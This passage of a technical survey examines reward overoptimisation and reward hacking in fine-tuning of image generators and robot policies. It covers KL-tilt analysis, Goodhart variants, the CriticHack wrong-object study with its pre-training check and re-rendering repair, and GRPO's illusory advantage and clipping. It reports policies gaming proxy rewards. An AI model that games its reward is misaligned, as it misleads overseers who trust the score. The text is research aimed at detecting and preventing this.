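At $\beta=0.5$ the optimal policy makes far fewer malformed pictures and slightly more clean ones, and people would prefer its output to the reference model's. The over-saturated share also nearly doubles, but a developer could easily miss this among the improvements. At $\beta=0.1$ more than three quarters of the pictures are over-saturated.

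The clean share rises and then falls because the policy's mean score rises past that of clean pictures. A small increase in pressure makes a kind of picture more common if its mean score exceeds the policy's current mean. Clean pictures score 0.5, above the reference model's 0.44, so their share grows at first. It peaks at 63.4% when the policy's mean reaches 0.5, at a $\beta$ of about 0.55, and then falls. The policy's mean score never falls as the pressure grows, because its rate of increase with $1/\beta$ equals the variance of the scores, which cannot be negative. The formula therefore predicts a rising score whether or not the policy is improving.

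As $\beta$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring pictures that the reference model can make. Means cease to matter, and the outcome depends on which kind fills the top of the score distribution. Shapira and colleagues give an exact expression that covers both extremes. For a kind with share $p$ under the reference model, the change in share is

$$p_\beta-p=\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

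where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over pictures of that kind and $m_0$ the average over all the others. For the over-saturated pictures at $\beta=0.2$, $m_1$ is 54.6, $m_0$ is 9.0 and $Z$ is 13.6, which gives an increase of 30 percentage points, from 10% to 40%. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the reference model almost always or almost never makes the kind in question, which limits the change unless the score difference is large enough to overcome it.

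Shapira and colleagues also point out that a few very high scorers can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose, in the invented example, that one in a hundred malformed pictures scores 0.95 instead of 0.2. Malformed pictures still average about 0.21, and weak pressure reduces their share from 30% to 18% at $\beta=0.5$ and 8% at $\beta=0.2$. Stronger pressure then raises it to 10% at $\beta=0.1$, 37% at $\beta=0.05$ and 98% at $\beta=0.02$. A short trial with mild settings would have suggested that training fixes the fault.

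### Goodhart's law and the gold reward model

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Before 2022, researchers had often seen this effect when training on learned rewards but had not measured it carefully, because doing so takes very many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their experiments used text, and later work on images has borrowed their terms.

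The stand-in, which Gao and colleagues called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised language models against the proxies, while tracking the gold score. For the optimisation, they used PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights.

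As KL grew, the proxy score went on rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The initial policy's score counts as zero. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it on values up to 60,000, where it still held. The gold curve has the same shape as people's valuation in the invented example, which rises from 0.39 to 0.41 and then drops to 0.35.

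Larger proxy reward models gave a smaller $b$ and therefore a gentler decline. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Policy size had little effect on where the gold score peaked. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues discuss four variants of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished. The regressional variant arises from noise. If the proxy equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $E$, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score delivers only the fraction

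$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

of the apparent gain. With equal variances, half the gain is real. Noise of this sort makes progress slower than it looks but never turns it into loss, so it cannot explain why the gold score fell.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, in which optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the proxy no longer tracks quality. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Colour saturation could play the same role in images. In the causal variant, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, so increasing the feature doesn't improve quality. In the adversarial variant, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do.

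The invented example shows that a fall can occur even when every picture resembles some that the reference model made. Over-saturated pictures already made up 10% of the reference model's output, and the reward model already scored them wrongly. Such an error does damage when the wrongly scored pictures are among those with the highest scores.

KL is an imperfect measure of how much a policy has been optimised. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ to make the same progress, and a policy can also change in ways that increase KL without affecting either score. A developer therefore cannot use a peak measured with one method to decide where to stop with another. The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for human labellers. Gao and colleagues note that two reward models may share errors, and that human labels can differ from what the labellers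 want, which their set-up does not capture.

### What further preference data can buy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, using the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers instead of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit. Overoptimisation evidently occurs even without an explicit reward model.

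Gao and colleagues had found no tidy rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true quality of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that no policy within a KL budget $K$, using $M$ pairwise comparisons, can improve average quality by more than

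$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise this limit. Data raises it very slowly. With $p=1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by about a fifth.

To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, either with best-of-$n$ or by applying the exponential tilt directly to 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, with noise-free labels and best-of-$n$, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained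 99.0%, so returns clearly diminish, but the exact form is less certain. They leave training an actual policy and using human preferences to future work. Applying their limit to image generators would require a further assumption about $p$, which nobody knows for images.

### Correlation that optimisation destroys

A reward model usually appears reliable on the reference model's pictures. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They call a proxy correlated if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

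The definition excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It is also less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable proxy, which Laidlaw and colleagues consider too restrictive because it requires the proxy to match the true reward up to scaling. A correlated proxy may be badly wrong about outputs that the base policy rarely produces.

In the invented example, the correlation between the reward model's scores and people's values is 0.58 over the reference model's pictures. Over the pictures of the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ it is −0.91, because almost all of them are either over-saturated or clean, and the reward model ranks those two kinds the wrong way round. That policy is worth 0.35 to people, below the reference model's 0.39, so it meets the definition of reward hacking. The policy at $\beta=0.2$ does not meet it, because it is still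 better than the reference model. It is slightly worse than the policy at $\beta=0.5$, though, and Gao and colleagues would call that overoptimisation. Whether a run counts as reward hacking can depend on which of these baselines a paper uses.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in four realistic settings and a small grid world. In every one, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and unrestrained optimisation pushed the true reward below its starting value. One setting was a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward favoured short commutes, and the proxy favoured high average speed. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. In their language-model setting, where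 a larger reward model supplied the true reward, it fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

They also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation under the base policy, $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\tilde R$ the changes in true and proxy reward, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

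Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the base policy. It grows much faster than KL when an output becomes many times more likely. A rise in the proxy guarantees a real improvement only if it is larger than the divergence term. In the invented example, the bound guarantees people a gain of at least 0.014 at $\beta=0.5$, where the actual gain is 0.019. At $\beta=0.1$ it allows a loss of up to 0.049, and the actual loss is 0.045. To use the bound, a developer would need to estimate $\kappa$ from human ratings of the base model's pictures.

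A more common way to validate a reward model is to measure its average error on held-out data. According to Luo and colleagues, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) showed that a low prediction error does not guarantee low regret, meaning the true reward lost relative to the best available policy. One reason is that average error weights each mistake by how often the reference model makes that picture, and the tilt from optimisation changes those frequencies.

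The invented reward model scores 10% of pictures 0.5 too high, for an average error of 0.05. Over-saturated pictures overtake clean ones at a $\beta$ of about 0.17. If the over-saturated pictures were a hundred times rarer, at 0.1%, and the malformed ones correspondingly more common, the average error would drop to 0.0005, which would look excellent in a validation report. The over-saturated pictures would still overtake the clean ones, at a $\beta$ of about 0.047. That takes less than four times as much optimisation pressure, because a picture's weight grows exponentially with its score, so the pressure needed grows only with the logarithm of rarity.

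### Where the derivation stops holding

Training would reach the optimal policy if it could adjust the probability of every picture separately and continued until nothing more could be gained. Shapira and colleagues say that PPO approximates this optimum when it runs close to convergence with a sufficiently flexible model. Image-generation runs often stop well before convergence, and a clipped update from a few dozen rollouts is a noisy step towards the optimum. GRPO also rescales the scores within each group, so the optimisation pressure can vary even when $\beta$ is fixed.

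Some runs have no KL penalty, including DanceGRPO's by default. With $\beta=0$, the formula gives a policy that makes only top-scoring pictures, and in practice the strength of the optimisation depends largely on when the developer stops training. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the tilt is still a useful description without a penalty. In their runs, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, and adding a penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, although they warn that this may be sensitive to the training settings.

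A more serious limit is that the tilt only reweights pictures the reference model already produces. Multiplying by $e^{r/\beta}$ leaves a zero probability at zero, and a negligible probability stays negligible unless the picture's score is extraordinarily high. Fine-tuning, however, changes network weights that affect every picture. An update that favours the more saturated pictures in one batch can shift the whole range, so the next batch includes pictures more saturated than any the reference model produced. The reward model then scores the most saturated of those highest. Luo and colleagues call the tilt a first-order description when training updates the whole denoising network, because such training also creates new behaviour.

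The formula is therefore more useful for predicting which known faults will spread at first than how far they will spread. Before training, a developer can sample pictures from the reference model, sort them into kinds and compare the mean score of each kind. These samples won't include faults that only emerge later in training, so the developer has to look for those in the policy's output as training proceeds.

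## A controlled test with robot policies

Testing the tilt formula's predictions requires knowing how good each rollout really was. A person has to judge each picture, but a robot simulator records the position of every object, so a program can check what the robot did without the camera images that the reward model scores. Luo and colleagues used a simulator this way in CriticHack, an October 2026 preprint. They trained simulated robots using visual reward models and counted how often the robots acted on the wrong object.

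### The tasks and the policy

In the drawer task, the instruction is "open the middle drawer", and the upper drawer starts partly open. The robot succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. If it fails but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the execution counts as a wrong-object failure. In the stacking task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on top of a wooden block. Beside the cube is a decoy, either blue or nearly the same red, and stacking the decoy instead counts as a wrong-object failure. In most of the other failures on both tasks, the robot achieves little.

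The robot's controller is a diffusion policy, which uses the current camera images to turn noise into a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out four of these movements, and the policy then generates the next sequence from new images. It generates 75 sequences in each run of the drawer task.

*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) had adapted PPO to this kind of policy by nesting one decision process inside another. The outer process is the robot's series of decisions, and the inner one is the series of denoising steps within each decision. Luo and colleagues used five denoising steps per decision and gave all five the same advantage. They trained all 252 million parameters of the denoising network for 40 rounds of 126 executions each, then evaluated the drawer policies on 512 fixed random seeds.

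The control runs repeated the training with a true reward taken from the simulator. For the drawer task, this reward was the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. The initial policy, algorithm and amount of training were the same, so a consistent difference in outcomes must come from the reward.

### Robometer and RoboReward-8B

Both reward models are vision-language models fine-tuned to score a video of a robot against a written instruction. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Robometer on over a million videos from 21 kinds of robot. For each frame, Robometer estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and the probability that it has succeeded. For successful demonstrations, the training target for progress rises steadily with time. Failed executions have no such target, so Robometer also learns to pick the better of two videos. To tie the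 score to the instruction, Liang and colleagues paired videos of different tasks and set the progress target to zero for the video that did not match it. Luo and colleagues gave Robometer eight frames per execution and used its success probability at the last frame as the reward.

RoboReward-8B gives a whole video a single score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 45,000 examples. Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not carried out.

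Both models have helped to train real robots. With RoboReward-8B as the reward, a robot's success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the reward. In Liang and colleagues' test of a different robot, Robometer raised success from 20% to 85%, while a smaller version of RoboReward reached 55%. They attributed the gap to RoboReward's tendency to give the highest score to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object, which training then reinforced. CriticHack tests whether the same fault can worsen while success also rises, and finds it in Robometer as well.

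### More successes and more wrong drawers

The main drawer experiments started from a policy trained only on demonstrations. This policy succeeded in 17.2% of executions and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
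| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer with its published recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| True reward | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Under the true reward, the interval for the change in wrong-object failures includes zero. Luo and colleagues later added three runs each for Robometer and the true reward. Wrong-object failures rose by 7.4 to 13.5 points in the eight Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the eight true-reward runs. Both groups ended at about the same KL divergence from the initial policy, so stronger optimisation doesn't explain the difference.

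The recipe published by Liang and colleagues penalizes every time step and ends the execution once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer executions, 89% of wrong-object failures reached this threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The wrong-object failures also reached it earlier on average, so they incurred a smaller time penalty.

The successes were also less clean under Robometer. Across its eight runs, about half of the increase in success came from executions in which the robot opened the upper drawer as well as the middle one.

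Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If only successes matter, training on Robometer improved the policy, though less than training on the true reward did. If opening the wrong drawer is as bad as opening the right one is good, the Robometer-trained policy's extra wrong openings roughly cancel its extra successes, and training on RoboReward-8B made the policy worse.

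Luo and colleagues also ran the policies, without further training, on a physical robot arm facing a cabinet built to match the simulated one. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the true reward. The 14.2-point difference between the two rewards has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true reward, but 120 trials per condition are too few to be confident of either increase.

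### Why the usual checks passed

A developer would normally check that the reward model separates successes from failures and that success rises during training. The first check often uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On the initial policy's executions, Robometer had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.850, but it barely separated successes from wrong-object failures (0.539). Against the other failures, its AUROC was 0.914.

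The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were not, so

$$0.850 \approx \tfrac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\tfrac{352}{424}\times 0.914.$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

The second check passed because successes and wrong-object failures both scored well above average. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all executions, so the tilt formula predicts that both outcomes will become more common and other failures less common. Luo and colleagues observed this in a second drawer study, which used a different initial policy, by comparing executions from the same seed before and after training. Over five Robometer runs, 302 other failures became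 successes, 189 other failures became wrong-object failures, and only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

Robometer's scores don't reliably reflect whether the robot acted on the object named in the instruction. When Luo and colleagues rescored stored executions under the instruction "open the top drawer", executions that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Under "pick up the cup", every kind of execution scored below 0.02. The score therefore depends heavily on the type of task and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, with an average of 4.91 compared with 4.83 for the right one. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines a related weakness, in which rewording an instruction changes the score of the same robot video.

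Both models were trained on examples with mismatched instructions, but evidently too few of these showed the robot performing the right action on the wrong object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples.

The CriticHack results qualify a finding by Lee and colleagues, who reported a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos and the performance of policies trained on it. Lee and colleagues measured performance by success rate. Success rate also rose in the CriticHack runs, so it would not have revealed the wrong-object failures on its own.

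### Predictions made before training

The stacking task was a stricter test because Luo and colleagues fixed their predictions before training. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, the policy mostly kept picking from the same place and so stacked the other cube. Wrong stacks therefore tend to replace correct ones, so the relevant comparison is between the mean scores of the two.

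Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. With the red cube in the first position and the near-red decoy in the second, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% over three training runs, while three runs on the true reward eliminated them.

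With the two cubes swapped, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.52 and correct ones 0.73. Luo and colleagues predicted no increase in wrong stacks, which fell from 18% to zero. In the third test, the red cube was back in the first position, but training used both the near-red and the blue decoy. Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube very low, which brought the average for wrong stacks below that for correct ones. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero, as predicted. Success exceeded 80% in both of these tests.

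The prediction also depends on choosing the right comparison. In the swapped placement, all executions averaged 0.34, so comparing wrong stacks with the overall mean, as in the drawer task, would have predicted an increase. The formula doesn't determine which outcomes replace each other, so Luo and colleagues inferred that from how the initial policy behaved when they swapped the cubes.

### Runs in which success fell

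In a second set of experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the denoising network and trained only a small selector that chooses one of 24 fixed noise sequences for it. The selector can change how often it uses existing movements but cannot create new ones, which removes the main complication of training the whole network. For the drawer task, the tilt formula gives the selector's exact optimum. They trained selectors with PPO and with GRPO, using groups of four executions and a KL penalty for GRPO.

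Wrong-object failures rose sharply in both GRPO runs on the drawer task with Robometer. In one run, they rose from 8 to 54 and successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while the mean score rose from 0.30 to 0.79. In the other, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 and successes fell from 10 to 4, a drop small enough to be chance. GRPO on the true reward reached 54 and 58 successes from the same starting points, so the algorithm could learn the task.

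The three PPO runs with Robometer followed the same pattern, so the fault is not specific to GRPO. The noise sequences with the highest scores mostly led to the wrong drawer, and strong optimisation concentrated on them. A developer who monitored success would have noticed this overoptimisation, but not the milder version in the main experiments.

Across both tasks and two reward models, 11 of 20 selector runs clearly increased wrong-object failures. The second reward model was LIV, which compares the final frame with the instruction. In the 26 cases where Luo and colleagues could apply the formula, its predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures and 0.79 with the measured changes in success. They set the strength of the tilt to match each run's actual score gain, so the predictions are not forecasts from the initial policy alone.

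For the full network, the formula predicted the direction of large changes better than their size. For the eight Robometer runs, it predicted a 7.2-point increase in wrong-object failures, while the actual increase averaged 10.2 points. When the reward came from a classifier that had learned to recognise success, the formula predicted a 33-point increase in success, but the actual increase was 16 points.

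### A check before optimisation

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation seeds.
2. Label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every execution with the reward model under consideration.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the executions they can replace. In the drawer task these are all executions, and in stacking they are the correct stacks.

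The check took 120 to 512 executions, while one training run took 5,040. The table shows the check's results in all nine studies that trained the full network. The second and third columns give the two mean scores from the fourth step.

| Study | Wrong object | Comparison | Prediction | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | rise | 14% → 26% |
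| Drawer, published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second initial policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | rise | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no rise | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, red cube first | 0.67 | 0.55 | rise | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, red cube second | 0.52 | 0.73 | no rise | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, red cube first, both decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | no rise | 18% → 0% |
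| Stacking, red cube first, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no rise | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were correct, although the rise from 14% to 16% is within the margin of error. Luo and colleagues made seven of them before training, all except those for the two drawer studies that used plain Robometer. The gap between the two means is a poor predictor of the size of the increase. The gap was larger for the second initial policy than for the first, but that policy's wrong-object failures rose only about a third as much.

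At every checkpoint of the second drawer study, both successes and wrong-object failures were above their initial rates. Stopping training early would therefore have given up some of the gain in success without eliminating the increase in wrong-object failures.

### Re-rendering the scene

A wrong-object failure gets a high score because an object that the instruction does not name visibly moves. Luo and colleagues' repair removes that movement from the images. After each execution, a program restores the stored simulator state for each of the eight frames, returns every unnamed object to its starting position and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction. In the drawer task, if the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show it moving its arm without opening anything.

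On the drawer task, three runs with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9 ± 3.7, almost the same as with the true reward. In the stacking placement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On the physical robot, policies trained with re-rendering opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on plain Robometer. Their success rates were about the same.

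Two controls help explain why the reset worked. Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back still produced 47 to 91 wrong stacks in 128 attempts, so the improvement came from the reset. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm was too strict for the drawer task. The initial policy had moved another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with this rule cut successes to 25.

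Because the repair removes information about what happened to unnamed objects from the reward model's input, the policy receives no penalty for disturbing them. The share of all executions that opened the upper drawer, including successful ones, rose by 4.7 percentage points with the re-rendered reward and by 5.0 with the true reward, which also ignores the upper drawer. Where such side effects matter, the reward would need a separate penalty for them.

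### What carries over to image generators

CriticHack covers two tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and its physical trials include only the drawer. In every study the initial policy already acted on the wrong object in 14% to 20% of executions, so optimisation had many existing errors to amplify. The check needs labels for every execution, and someone must know in advance what kind of failure to look for. The repair needs a simulator during training, though the resulting policies can run on a real robot.

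An image reward model can fail for the same reason. It can have a good overall AUROC because most bad pictures are easy to recognise, yet score one attractive kind of fault nearly as high as a good picture. The same check can be run on the reference model's pictures, but people would have to label them, since generated pictures come with no record of object positions. Without that record, nobody can reset part of the scene and render it again. An image-editing model might remove a suspect feature, but its own errors could affect the score.

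The kind of fault also differs between robots and image generators. The robot did the wrong thing, but the camera recorded it accurately, and the robot could raise its score only by moving its arm and the objects in the scene. The closest equivalent in image generation is a well-made picture of the wrong subject. An image generator controls every pixel, so it can also raise its score with colours and textures that no camera would record. A check made before training may miss these.

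## What the PPO and GRPO updates add

The tilt formula uses the reward model's scores as they are, whereas GRPO first divides them by the spread within their group. This division can make the optimisation much stronger for some prompts than for others.

### Small differences and full-size updates

Suppose a reward model scores four pictures for one prompt at 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304, and four pictures for another prompt at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The standard deviation is about 0.0011 in the first group and 0.11 in the second. After dividing by the standard deviation, both groups have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so a gap of 0.001 moves the policy as much as a gap of 0.1. In the tilt formula, the effective $\beta$ is one hundred times smaller for the prompt with the close scores.

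The harm depends on where the small differences come from. Random errors favour different pictures in each batch, so they mostly cancel out over time, though they make training slower and less steady. The effect of a consistent bias builds up instead. If the reward model adds 0.001 for stronger colour and the pictures in a group are otherwise equally good, colour decides the ranking and the policy gets a full-size update towards stronger colour. The pictures in a group probably also become more alike as training narrows the policy's output. Without the division, the updates would then shrink.

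Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this effect "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. Their remedy is a model that compares two pictures at a time. The reward for picture $i$ in a group of $G$ is its win rate,

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(x_i\succ x_j),$$

the share of the other pictures that it beats. They trained FLUX this way and compared it with Flow-GRPO runs that used ordinary scores, all on the same 5,000 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt. UniGenBench (their own benchmark) and T2I-CompBench test how well pictures follow the prompt. None of the runs used PickScore or ImageReward as a reward.

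| Reward | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX) | 61.3 | 48.2 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 46.8 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 49.2 | 22.61 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 50.2 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| Pairwise win rate | 69.5 | 51.9 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

Training on HPSv2 lowered both prompt-following scores, which supports the claim of reward hacking. Training on UnifiedReward raised every measure in the table, so the evidence of hacking there comes from sample images that become unnaturally dark.

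The win-rate run did best throughout, but a reduction in illusory advantage may not be the reason. Pref-GRPO still divides the win rates by their standard deviation. Four pictures in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which again gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so near-ties still produce full-size updates. Win rates do limit the influence of a single extreme score, and a model that compares two pictures side by side may rank them more reliably. The pairwise model, UnifiedReward-Think, also differs from the reward models in the other runs and may judge pictures better. Training on win rates computed from UnifiedReward's own scores could separate these explanations, but none of the runs in the table does this.

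Flow-GRPO may also be less prone to the problem than its equations imply. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that Flow-GRPO's implementation subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the two groups above made up a batch, that standard deviation would be about 0.083. Advantages would then run from −0.018 to 0.018 in the close group and from −1.8 to 1.8 in the other. Near-ties would hardly move the policy unless scores were close across the whole batch. Wang and colleagues derive illusory advantage from the group-wise formula. If their Flow-GRPO runs used the batch-wide version, the effect was much weaker in those runs than in the derivation.

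Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that batch-wide division doesn't protect against a consistent bias within groups. They used an existing reward that measures how accurately a generator removes noise added to its own picture. Among pictures for the same GenEval prompt, this reward had a correlation of −0.75 with visual complexity, which they estimated from file size. It ranked the more correct picture higher in only 48% of pairs. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this reward with Flow-GRPO and a KL penalty, the GenEval score fell from 0.687 to 0.474, and the average file size on those prompts shrank from 334 to 213 KiB. The reward wasn't a preference model, but the result applies to any reward used with GRPO, because the update depends only on differences between pictures for the same prompt. A developer should therefore test a reward model on such pictures.

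### Why clipping restrains so few good samples

The clip in PPO and GRPO is meant to limit how far one batch can move the policy. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that it works unevenly in flow-matching models. Each denoising step is a Gaussian draw, so the logarithm of its importance ratio has a simple form:

$$\log\rho_t=-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot z}{\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}}-\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2|\Delta t|}.$$

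Here $\Delta\mu$ is the old policy's predicted mean minus the new policy's, and $z$ is the noise drawn when the old policy made the picture. The term containing $z$ averages to zero, while the squared term always lowers the ratio.

Write $\lambda$ for $\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2/(\sigma_t^2|\Delta t|)$, the squared movement of the mean relative to the noise. The log-ratio then has mean $-\lambda/2$ and variance $\lambda$. While $\lambda$ is near zero, about half of all ratios exceed 1. At $\lambda=4$ only 16% do, and at $\lambda=16$ only 2%. Because $\lambda$ adds up changes over every number that represents the picture, it can become large even when each change is small. (The calculation treats $z$ as unrelated to $\Delta\mu$, which is only approximate because the update is computed from the same rollouts.)

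Only the upper limit, $1+\epsilon$, restrains steps with a positive advantage. In a Flow-GRPO run, Wang and colleagues found no ratios above this limit at any denoising step. Many ratios fell below the lower limit, but only at the last step. The limits therefore never restrained moves towards high-scoring pictures, though they did restrain some moves away from low-scoring ones.

Wang and colleagues call the unrestrained updates overconfident. The term is loose, because a ratio below 1 means the step has become less probable. The underlying problem is that the policy can change a lot without triggering the upper limit.

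GRPO-Guard adds the squared term back and multiplies the result by $\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}$, leaving $-\Delta\mu\cdot z$. This quantity averages to zero and no longer contains the noise level, so the same clip width can be used for all steps. GRPO-Guard also reweights the steps, because their gradient sizes differed about 20-fold in Flow-GRPO. This reduces the difference to about 2.5-fold.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two generators, without a KL penalty. Their held-out measure is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores, scaled so that the original generator scores 1.

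| Generator and algorithm | Reward | Reward score, plain | Reward score, GRPO-Guard | Held-out average, plain | Held-out average, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
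| FLUX, DanceGRPO | Text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

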